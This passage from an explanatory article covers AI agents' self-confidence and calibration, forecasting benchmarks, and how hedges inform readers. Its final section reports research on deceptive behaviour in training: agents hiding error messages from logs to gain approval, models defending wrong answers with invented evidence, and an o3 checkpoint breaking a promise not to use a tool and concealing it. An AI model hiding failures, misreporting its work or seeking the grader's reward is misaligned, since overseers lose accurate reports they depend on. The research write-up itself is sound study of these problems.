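Their first method measures how far the model's internal state moves during the task. If h_t is the list of activations at one point and h_{t+1} the list at the next, the movement is

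1 − (h_t · h_{t+1}) / (‖h_t‖ ‖h_{t+1}‖)

which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The method summarises this and related measures in 28 numbers, and a logistic regression turns those into a probability.

The other method, the Action Representation Probe, uses only the moments when the agent has just chosen an action. It averages the model's last-layer activations over these moments, compresses the average to 64 numbers, and predicts success from those.

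The researchers tested both on short tasks with command lines, databases and Python, using three models. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, the results were:

| Source of the estimate | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities alone | 0.55 |
| Holistic Trajectory Calibration | 0.70 |
| Movement of the internal state | 0.70 |
| Action Representation Probe | 0.76 |

The probe did best on average, while measuring movement was no better than reading the trace. In one combination, the probe did worse than reading the trace, with an AUROC of 0.65 against 0.70.

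The three models are small (6.7 to 14 billion parameters) and old (released in 2023 and 2024), and they had at most ten turns to complete each task. The same probe may not work as well on a current model during hours of work. Mammen and colleagues also didn't compare the probe with simply asking the model. A probe that predicts success may only have learned to recognise which kinds of task are hard, which is useful but isn't quite what people mean by an agent knowing that it has succeeded.

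### Are newer models better at this?

The most systematic record comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, who have extended their reliability study to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. On GAIA, calibration has improved but discrimination still has not. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests for a simulated airline, discrimination has generally improved too.

OpenAI's models show the improvement on τ-bench. The project scores calibration as 1 minus the calibration error, so higher is better. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a calibration score of 0.73 and an AUROC of 0.57. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 0.89 and 0.72 for the successor model. Both results come from only 26 tasks, which each agent repeated five times.

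Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines the two benchmarks. Calibration scores range from 0.36 to 0.93, but AUROC ranges only from 0.54 to 0.75. Even the agent with the best AUROC would give a randomly chosen failure higher confidence than a randomly chosen success about a quarter of the time.

More capable agents are not reliably better at predicting their own success. In the GAIA results on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, the three most accurate agents solve 73% to 79% of tasks and have AUROCs of 0.57, 0.63 and 0.72. The three least accurate solve 13% to 26% and have AUROCs of 0.72, 0.73 and 0.76.

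Some of the gain in calibration may not reflect better self-knowledge. If an agent always predicts an 80% chance of success but solves 30% of tasks, its calibration error is 0.5. If a new version makes the same prediction but solves 75%, the error falls to 0.05, even though the agent is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. This matters for subscriptions because product changes usually fail. An agent that succeeds at most of its tasks could look well calibrated on benchmarks and still be far too optimistic about revenue.

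Faulty grading can make agents look more overconfident than they are, because an agent that confidently solves a task may be marked wrong. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, and calibration improved noticeably when Princeton removed those tasks. Similar errors might account for part of the gap between predicted and measured success on SWE-bench Pro, but they would have to be very common to explain Gemini's gap, where the predicted rate was 77% and the measured rate was 22%.

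### Information that does help

Giving agents more information worsened their predictions of their own success in one study but improved them in another. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gave agents four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. To do well on most of them, an agent had to find a specialised published model and run it correctly. Some agents got only the task description, others were also told which model to use or how to run it, and some got a full recipe. In half of the configurations, the agent also had to predict its own score.

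The agents overestimated their scores on average. Their errors were smaller when they had more information about the task, and the full recipe reduced the errors by far the most.

The recipe also raised the agents' actual scores, so part of the gap may have closed because the work improved. The finding is still compatible with the one about patches, because an agent can learn from a recipe what good work requires, but when it looks at its own finished patch it mostly sees something that looks right.

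Telling agents to check their work had little effect. Even when the prompt forbade them to submit an answer until their own checks had convinced them it was correct, only 22% of runs compared the result with any reference, up from 19% without that instruction. About three quarters checked only the format. With a tool that scored the answer against the correct solution, the share of runs with a real comparison roughly tripled, and the agents' predictions became much more accurate.

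The sign-up agent can't have such a tool. But the agent in the galaxy task could also consult examples with known distances, and the company's record of past redesigns would serve a similar purpose for the sign-up agent.

### From passing a test to raising subscriptions

In all these experiments, success meant passing a benchmark's check soon after the run, either a set of tests or a comparison with an answer key. Kaddour and colleagues, who studied only code, note that agents' overconfidence may look different where success is ambiguous or subjective.

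If the sign-up agent says it is 90% sure of success, it may well mean that the page works, but the company could take 90% as the chance of more subscriptions. To estimate that chance, the company would need to know how often redesigns raise subscriptions, even if the agent's 90% were perfectly calibrated for whether the page works. The person who asks the agent should therefore name the outcome, the date and the comparison, for example "What is the chance that paid subscriptions next quarter will be higher than they would have been with the old page?"

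Researchers have not measured how well agents answer that kind of question about their own work. The closest evidence comes from tests in which language models forecast events in the world.

### Forecasting events in the world

The questions in ForecastBench are about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and others are generated automatically from databases, such as those of economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. A program adds new questions and records the outcomes every night.

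ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points. The institute expected the models to catch up around November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

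The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives the benchmark's latest results. A system from the company Cassi AI leads, and models from xAI and Google DeepMind are also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Entrants may add tools and extra information or combine several forecasts, so these are not necessarily language models working alone.

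Parity between the superforecasters and current models is an estimate, because the two groups never answered the same questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered their set in mid-2024, with many questions and little time, and that the benchmark adjusts for difficulty to compare the two groups. AI developers also now know what the database questions look like. Good Judgment employs superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check these facts about the design.

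The human score also depends heavily on a small number of market questions. The superforecasters had 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions, and each set counts for half of their score, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of how ForecastBench calculates its scores. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that the results it examined do not conclusively show that any AI system equals a superforecaster. In one of those results, a language model narrowly beat a human crowd, but only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd.

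The best AI systems forecast many public events about as well as very skilled people, or nearly so. Systems of the same kind have a much worse record of predicting whether their own code works.

### How far does this carry over?

The sign-up report could contain two forecasts. In the earlier example, subscriptions had a 70% chance of rising for any reason, and the redesign had a 32% chance of contributing.

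The question "Will paid subscriptions be higher next quarter than this quarter?" resembles ForecastBench's database questions, so there is some reason to expect a useful answer from a good forecasting system that has several years of the company's figures. The evidence is indirect, because the company's figures are private, there is no market estimate to draw on, and less has probably been written about one firm's customers than about inflation or share prices.

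ForecastBench offers much less support for the forecast about the redesign's contribution, because its questions are about what will happen, not what caused it. A company could instead ask the agent to forecast the result of a randomised test. The closest example is UX-1, the system that predicted the winners of past website tests, but it was predicting the results of changes that other people had made.

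A fresh agent with no stake in the work can still be overconfident, as the reviewers of the SWE-bench Pro patches were. So besides using a fresh agent, a company should probably withhold the polished description of the new page at first and ask for an estimate based on the type of change and the company's past results. The agent can then raise or lower the estimate as it learns more, and explain each adjustment. Nobody has yet tested this on business outcomes, though it follows the pattern of the coding results.

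ForecastBench also scores forecasts on hundreds of questions, and a company can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose an agent gave each of the last 20 redesigns about an 80% chance of raising subscriptions, and randomised tests found that four did. When the agent next says 80%, the company should start from an estimate closer to 20%.

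## When does hedging inform the reader, and when does it not?

If an agent gives every redesign an 80% chance of success, the company can't use that figure to tell which redesigns are more likely to succeed, even once it has learned that only 20% do. A hedge, which is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I could not confirm", can be uninformative for the same reason. If an agent puts the same hedge in every report, readers can't use it to tell good work from bad.

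### Informative hedges and blanket caveats

An informative hedge varies with the evidence, specifies which part is in doubt and helps the reader decide what to do. Suppose the sign-up agent writes, "I tested payment in Chrome, but I couldn't test it in Safari." The agent would have left this out if it had tested both browsers. The sentence casts no doubt on the rest of the page, and someone at the company can test payment in Safari in five minutes by buying a subscription on an iPhone.

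A blanket caveat is one the agent attaches to every report, such as "Results may vary, so please review all changes carefully." The caveat is as likely to appear when the work is good as when it is bad, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. Reading it therefore gives the reader no reason to change their mind about the quality of the work.

Many hedges fall somewhere in between:

| Sentence in the report | Does it depend on the evidence? | What the company can do about it |
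|---|---|---|
| "Results may vary." | No | Nothing in particular |
| "I'm only fairly confident in this page." | Perhaps | Recheck the whole page |
| "I couldn't test payment in Safari." | Yes | Try a purchase in Safari |
| "Clicks rose, but I don't know if you ran a promotion that week." | Yes | Look at the marketing calendar |

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) recounts the linguist George Lakoff's 1973 observation that hedges can make a statement more or less fuzzy. The hedges in the last two sentences in the table make them less fuzzy, because they mark where the agent's knowledge stops.

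Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic constantly add caveats that have little to do with whether a claim is true. This is one person's impression, but OpenAI seems to have noticed a similar problem, since its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant aimed to reduce both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". The same model can evidently hedge where it has no reason to and sound certain where it should hedge.

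Hedges can also vary with something other than the evidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding by Jackson and colleagues that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Given the same evidence, a worried manager would then get less information about the risk than a relaxed one.

### Do models' hedges match their confidence?

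Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure this. They score each assertion A in a response on two scales from 0 to 1:

- **Decisiveness, dec(A):** the probability that a reader would give the assertion, judging only by how the response words it.
- **Confidence, conf(A):** how consistently the model gives the same answer. The researchers ask the question 20 more times and take the share of answers that don't contradict A.

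For a response with n assertions, the score is

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose a model answers that someone was born in 1961, and 8 of its 20 further answers give a different year, so its confidence is 0.6. If it states the year flatly, with a decisiveness of 1, its faithfulness is 0.6. If it writes "I think it was 1961" and readers take that to mean 65% confidence, its faithfulness is 0.95.

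To compare models, the researchers average this score so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that never hedges then gets about 0.5. When they tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions with an ordinary prompt, none hedged, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain helped only a little. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on questions about obscure subjects, but 0.59 on questions that people typed into a search engine.

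The average rewards blanket caveats. If a model worded every answer so that readers took it as 50% likely, its decisiveness would differ from its confidence by 0.25 on average, and it would score 0.75. That is higher than the score of any model in the study, although the hedges carry no information. A useful test must also check whether decisiveness rises with confidence. In the two best cases that Yona and colleagues plotted, the correlation was weak, with models hedging when they were confident and answering flatly when they were not. *MetaFaith* (2025), a later study of the same problem, adds a rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which gives no credit for hedging every answer equally.

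Models had not improved much by 2026. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* (May 2026), Yona and colleagues reported that the best models of the time scored 0.5 to 0.7 on the same measure. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues also found the gap in strong models and tried to close it by training them on answers with suitable hedges added.

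*Wrong with Confidence* (November 2026) found that hedges help readers spot errors slightly. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40% of the time. These figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, so a reader who saw no hedge could lower their estimate of the risk of error only from 44% to 40%. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56 for separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance.

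Some questions in the same study left out something essential, such as which person or place they were about. Answering them required a guess, and 52% of the answers were wrong. Yet the models hedged these wrong answers about as often as their wrong answers to complete questions. Only 27 of 471 answers stated the assumption or pointed out what was missing. An agent reporting on subscriptions without billing data is in a similar position, and the most useful thing it can write is what it lacked and what it assumed instead.

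These experiments used short factual questions. Also, a hedge that matches a model's confidence can still mislead. If the sign-up agent predicted growth in 20 out of 20 attempts, "subscriptions will rise" would count as perfectly faithful, even though the evidence supports only a one-in-three chance. A hedge in a final report has to match both the evidence and the model's confidence.

### How readers interpret hedges

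*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident various sentences sounded. Five people rated each of these examples:

| Wording | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm positive that…" | 85–95 | 90 |
| A plain statement with no hedge | 70–85 | 78 |
| "The general consensus is that…" | 60–80 | 70 |
| "I would say…" | 55–70 | 62 |
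| "If I recall correctly, it might have been…" | 45–65 | 55 |
| "I cannot confirm…" | 25–45 | 35 |

Six sentences are too few to establish what each phrase means, but two of the ratings are suggestive. The plain statement scored higher than the one that appealed to a consensus, so an agent that leaves out a hedge may convey a lot of confidence without intending to. "I cannot confirm" scored 35, although it gives no probability. A company that reads "I could not confirm that subscriptions rose" might take it as mildly bad news when the agent only meant that it had no access to billing.

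In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers and explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answer more accurate. The researchers then rewrote the explanations to include phrases such as "I am not sure", chosen according to the model's internal confidence. These phrases brought people's estimates closer to the model's accuracy and helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

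An agent's final report often includes a long list of completed steps, and this finding suggests that the list could raise a company's trust in the forecast at the end. The agent should put the main doubt near the top, so that readers see it before the list.

The wording of a hedge can change how much readers rely on an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But…"*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but…"), people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but…") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Perhaps readers take the impersonal hedge as a remark about medicine in general and the first-person hedge as a warning about this answer.

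Where the hedges appear matters even more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with a model and decided on each turn whether to accept its contribution. When the researchers hedged exactly the turns where the model was wrong, people accepted 34% of those turns, down from 59%. Their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed (74%, down from 79%). People noticed the doubt more than they acted on it. On the hedged turns, their rating of the model's confidence fell by 50 points, but their estimate that it was correct fell by only 17.

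When hedges were placed according to the model's own uncertainty, 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones received them. Acceptance fell by about 16 points on the errors the model flagged and by about 18 points across all correct turns. Neither change was statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent with poorly placed hedges, which reduce trust in good work as much as in bad.

The experiment therefore shows that readers can use hedges well, but only when the hedges are placed accurately. No agent can place them that precisely in a forecast about next quarter, but an agent can do so when it reports a test it skipped, because the trace shows the omission.

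### Words with agreed meanings

Models use many hedges. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives examples ranging from "perhaps" and "there's a chance" to "sounds familiar" and "is what comes to mind". Readers can't be expected to know whether "sounds familiar" means 40% or 70%. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists had the same problem long before language models, and both tried to solve it by giving certain words fixed meanings.

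In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, recalled that his office had warned in 1951 that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the chance of an attack at about 65 percent. The official was startled, having assumed it was much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what chance they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

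Kent proposed a short list of terms, each with a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies now follow the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in its current form in 2015. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own scale.

| Kent (1964) | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
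| – | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| – | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

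An intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would call it "about as likely as not", so an agent that uses either scale's terms should also give their ranges. The ranges are also wide. Under ICD 203, the redesign is "unlikely" to raise subscriptions at its estimated 32% chance, and would be at 43% too. But the company's $50,000 advertising offer breaks even at 42%, so the company should buy at 43% and not at 32%.

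The IPCC's system and ICD 203 both keep the likelihood of an event separate from confidence in the judgement. The IPCC rates confidence from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far the sources agree. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two.

The sign-up agent needs this distinction too. Its 32% estimate is based on other companies' success rates and guesses about clicks, so the agent should have low confidence in it. The agent could be much more confident if the same figure came from a hundred of the company's own redesigns. The best decision today might be the same either way, but with the low-confidence estimate, the company has a good reason to look up its records before deciding, because the estimate could easily move past 42%.

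Publishing a scale does not guarantee that readers will use it. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probability the scientists had in mind. Even with the IPCC's definitions in front of them, people gave estimates too close to 50%. They put "very likely" well below the IPCC's minimum of 90% and "very unlikely" above its maximum of 10%.

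Readers' estimates came closer to the official meaning when the researchers put the range inside the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", though many still fell outside that range. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern across 24 countries and 17 languages in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). An agent's report therefore needs to put the number beside the word, since a glossary at the end would do little good.

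### OpenAI's ranking of hedged answers

In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the guideline on uncertainty ranks five outcomes, from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI's order makes sense, but a model can't decide when to hedge from the order alone. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, it scores 4p − 2 points on average when stated confidently and 2p − 1 when hedged. The confident answer scores more when p is above 50%, and giving no answer is better when p is below 50%, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer loses 5 points instead of 2, a confident answer scores 7p − 5 on average, and hedging is best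 when p is between 50% and 80%. How much a model should hedge therefore depends on how bad a confident mistake would be, and OpenAI doesn't assign values to the outcomes.

The ranking also depends on each answer being either right or wrong, which is true of naming the capital of Australia but not of a 32% forecast.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI rejects a reply that begins "Well, I'm not really sure, and it's hard to say" and dismisses the whole matter as speculation. It approves a reply that gives the reported reasons and some possible ones, then notes that neither company has confirmed them. The rejected reply contains nothing false, but it leaves out useful information the model had.

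OpenAI also treats needless doubt as a minor issue, for example when a model correctly recalls a well-known string of characters and adds "If I remember correctly." But if a poem has to follow a difficult syllable pattern, it is a violation for the model not to suggest that the user double-check the syllables.

### Should the report include a number?

There are decent reasons for OpenAI's default against percentages. In casual conversation a percentage sounds odd, and it can suggest that the model calculated it when it didn't. Models' percentages are also often inaccurate. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* mentions a 2023 study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of the explanations' quality. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates for its own patches were also far too high.

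But these are mostly objections to bad estimates, and putting an estimate into words doesn't make it more accurate. If Gemini had written that its patches would "probably" work, it would have been just as wrong, and nobody could have measured by how much.

Numbers also preserve information that verbal terms lose. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of world events to the ranges that common verbal terms stand for, including the terms recommended to intelligence analysts. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. This is some evidence that precise probabilities are useful even for messy events, though it comes from practised forecasters who got regular scores. The same precision may not be justified for an agent that has never seen the results of its forecasts.

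Some principals may worry that stating uncertainty as a number will make the agent look unsure of its work. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested a similar worry about news and statistics. In five experiments with 5,780 people, stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words instead of numbers.

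When a decision depends on the forecast, an agent's report should normally include a number, and the company can make this a standing instruction. The agent should round the number to the precision the evidence supports. For uncertain quantities, OpenAI's guideline sensibly recommends round figures, words like "about" and, where appropriate, a range. "About one in three, and anywhere from 19% to 57% depending on how often your redesigns succeed" is better than "32.0%". It is also better than "unlikely", because the range from 19% to 57% covers four terms in ICD 203, from "very unlikely" to "likely".

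Adding a probability to a fact the agent has checked makes the report less clear. If the test suite passed, "the tests passed" is clearer than "I am 99% sure the tests passed".

### What too much doubt costs

Underclaiming makes a report less useful to its readers, though it can look safe because nobody can accuse the agent of promising too much.

If every report advises a full review, developers may recheck sound work. For example, an agent might complete 50 jobs for a company, 5 of them with a serious defect, and a developer might need two hours to check each job. Checking all 50 would take 100 hours and find all 5 defects. If the agent instead flagged 8 jobs, including 4 of the defective ones, the developer would find those 4 defects in 16 hours and miss one. Finding the fifth would take another 84 hours, which might be worthwhile for a payment system but hardly for a page of staff photographs.

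The developer probably won't read all 50 reports so carefully. Hospital software has had a similar problem with warnings that appear too often. Van der Sijs and colleagues' review of earlier studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts when prescribing drugs, partly because so many of the alerts were irrelevant. If the developer gets used to skipping "please review carefully", they may well skip it on the one report where the agent had seen payments fail.

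Reporting doubt about finished work can also lead someone to repeat it. *Callability Is Not Operability* compared agents' reports with the state of the system and found that some agents reported failure or doubt after a change had gone through. If the change was a refund, a manager who believes the report might refund the customer again.

Finally, the company may not use good work at all. Suppose a randomised test has favoured the new page, so that the redesign has an 85% chance of raising subscriptions. The $50,000 of advertising is then worth

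0.85 × 120,000 − 50,000 = 52,000

on average. If the agent writes only that "the early signs are encouraging, but nothing is certain", a cautious manager might guess 40% and turn the offer down. The company would give up an expected $52,000, more than four times the $11,600 it would lose on average by believing the inflated report on the same page when the chance was 32%.

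## Why does training reward claims that go too far?

Much of an agent's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. If it can't see the outcome, its score depends on how the work looks, so training may not remove reports that claim too much or too little, even though both cost the company money.

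### A grader who reads only the report

Suppose an agent in training redesigns 1,000 sign-up pages, and a grader approves or rejects each redesign after reading only the agent's report on it. The grader approves 80% of the redesigns whose reports contain "subscriptions should rise" and 65% of those whose reports contain "effect on subscriptions not measured". The work is equally good in both groups.

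At first, the agent makes the prediction in 100 of 1,000 reports. The grader approves 80 of these and 585 of the other 900. If the developer trains the model to write reports like the approved ones, the share with the prediction rises from 10% to 80/665, or 12%. Each round multiplies the odds of the prediction by 0.80/0.65, or about 1.23. After 10 rounds the agent makes the prediction in 47% of its reports, and after 20 rounds in 88%.

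The calculation doesn't use the subscription figures, so the result would be the same whether every redesign raised subscriptions or none did. The grader approves most honest reports, but training responds to the difference between the two approval rates, so a modest preference for claims that go too far is enough to reward them. If the grader approved "subscriptions will rise by 15%" even more often, the same process would favour that claim.

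These approval rates are invented, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

### What the evaluator believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turned this problem into mathematics. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of attempts and the developer trains the model towards whatever their choices seem to value. In their version, the evaluator sees only part of what happened:

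1. The agent's work produces a sequence of states, s, which covers everything that happens on the computer. Its true value to the evaluator is the return, G(s).
2. The evaluator sees only some observations, O(s), such as a log file.
3. From these, the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each sequence s′ that might have happened.
4. The evaluator then values the attempt at its average return under that belief:

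G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation, then with enough comparisons RLHF favours the agent with the highest average G_obs, even if another agent has a higher average G.

The evaluator overestimates an attempt when G_obs is above G, and underestimates it when G_obs is below G. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a trained agent can fail compared with a truly optimal one. In deceptive inflation, the trained agent causes more overestimation and looks better overall. In overjustification, it causes less underestimation but delivers less of what the evaluator wants. They prove that if RLHF prefers a worse agent to the optimal one, that agent must show at least one of these failures.

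In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The CUDA installation works half the time, and the agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. The drivers are worth 1 point, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 6 if the agent hides the error messages.

If the log shows only the drivers, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1 point, or hidden a failure, which is worth 1 − 5 − 1 = −5. Suppose the evaluator thinks these are equally likely and so values the log at −2. An openly reported failure is worth −4.

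| | CUDA installs | CUDA fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing errors, true and believed value | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Hiding errors, believed value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |
| Hiding errors, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |

Training therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, because hiding them looks one point better than showing them, even though it is actually half a point worse. This happens even though the evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time. To remove the incentive, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure whenever the log showed no errors.

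A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem. In another example, an agent installs NumPy, a mathematics package, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. Success earns 5 points, failure loses 1, and each happens half the time, so the attempt is worth 2 points on average. The agent can prove its success with a long log, but this loses a point because the evaluator has to read it, which lowers the average to 1.5. If the evaluator gives only a 10% chance that silence means success, a quiet attempt appears to be worth −0.25, and training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour-long meeting recounting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss the next steps.

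The sign-up agent could fail in both ways. It might leave a failed payment test out of its report, or write forty unnecessary tests so that it can report more passes.

However, the model leaves out an important part of the problem, which is that an agent can tell the evaluator how things went. In the model, the evaluator's observations depend only on what happens on the computer. Lang and colleagues mention this omission, giving the example of an AI system that manages your savings and assures you they are growing when they aren't. A final report about subscriptions is another such case. The incentive to inflate is probably stronger here, because the agent only has to write a sentence, and no log can show that it is false.

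The evaluator could avoid the error if it knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly from that. For example, an evaluator that knew the agent predicts growth after every redesign would learn nothing from the prediction and give it no credit. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

### More persuasive, but no more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models better at persuading real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. For the questions, they tried two rewards, one based on people's verdicts on similar answers and one based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests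 of their own.

The researchers then asked 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes for each. They paid the evaluators more for correct verdicts. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure how often the evaluators were wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong work that evaluators accepted |
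|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The question-answering model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests while partly wrong.

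The models had about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than current agents, and the evaluators had little time. But the evaluators could at least read the passage or run the program, whereas a grader can't see next quarter's subscription figures no matter how much time they have.

Language models can be poor graders too. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model trained by reinforcement learning increasingly claimed that its answers met the grading criteria, even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. The judge, also a language model, could still score these answers highly. To measure the effect, the researchers had the judge regrade suspicious answers and quote the text that met each criterion. A heading with nothing under it no longer earned credit. This judge resembles the invented grader who reads only the report, except that it could overlook missing work even with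 the whole answer in front of it.

### Learning what the grader wants

An agent might pick up a habit of making confident claims from such training without knowing why they scored well. It might also learn to work out what the grader rewards and then provide it, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were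 swapped.

Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed. The researchers compared an early and a late version of o3 from OpenAI's training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
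| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it thought the grader wanted. In one run, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that it was usually graded on passing tests. It promised not to use the tool, used it anyway and did not tell the user. The late version was also more sensitive than the early one in a second task, where the agent was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

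Before they extended the method to honesty, Højmark and colleagues tried it on harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tasks, later versions increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the trend was weaker on some tasks. The researchers examined several alternative explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

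All of these versions came from a run without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment also tested promises and falsified records, not forecasts. Still, it suggests one reason an agent might inflate a report even after its principal has asked for honesty. If training has taught the agent that graders prefer reports of completed tasks and good news, it may give the company such reports too.

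The 9% is more encouraging, because the late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made the model's honesty depend more on what it thought the grader rewarded. This could help a developer whose grader does reward honest reports, but the model could also stop being honest once it thinks nobody is grading it.

### Why guessing beats admitting ignorance

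Even if the grader waits a quarter and sees the subscription figures, training might favour claims that go too far, because of how most tests award points.

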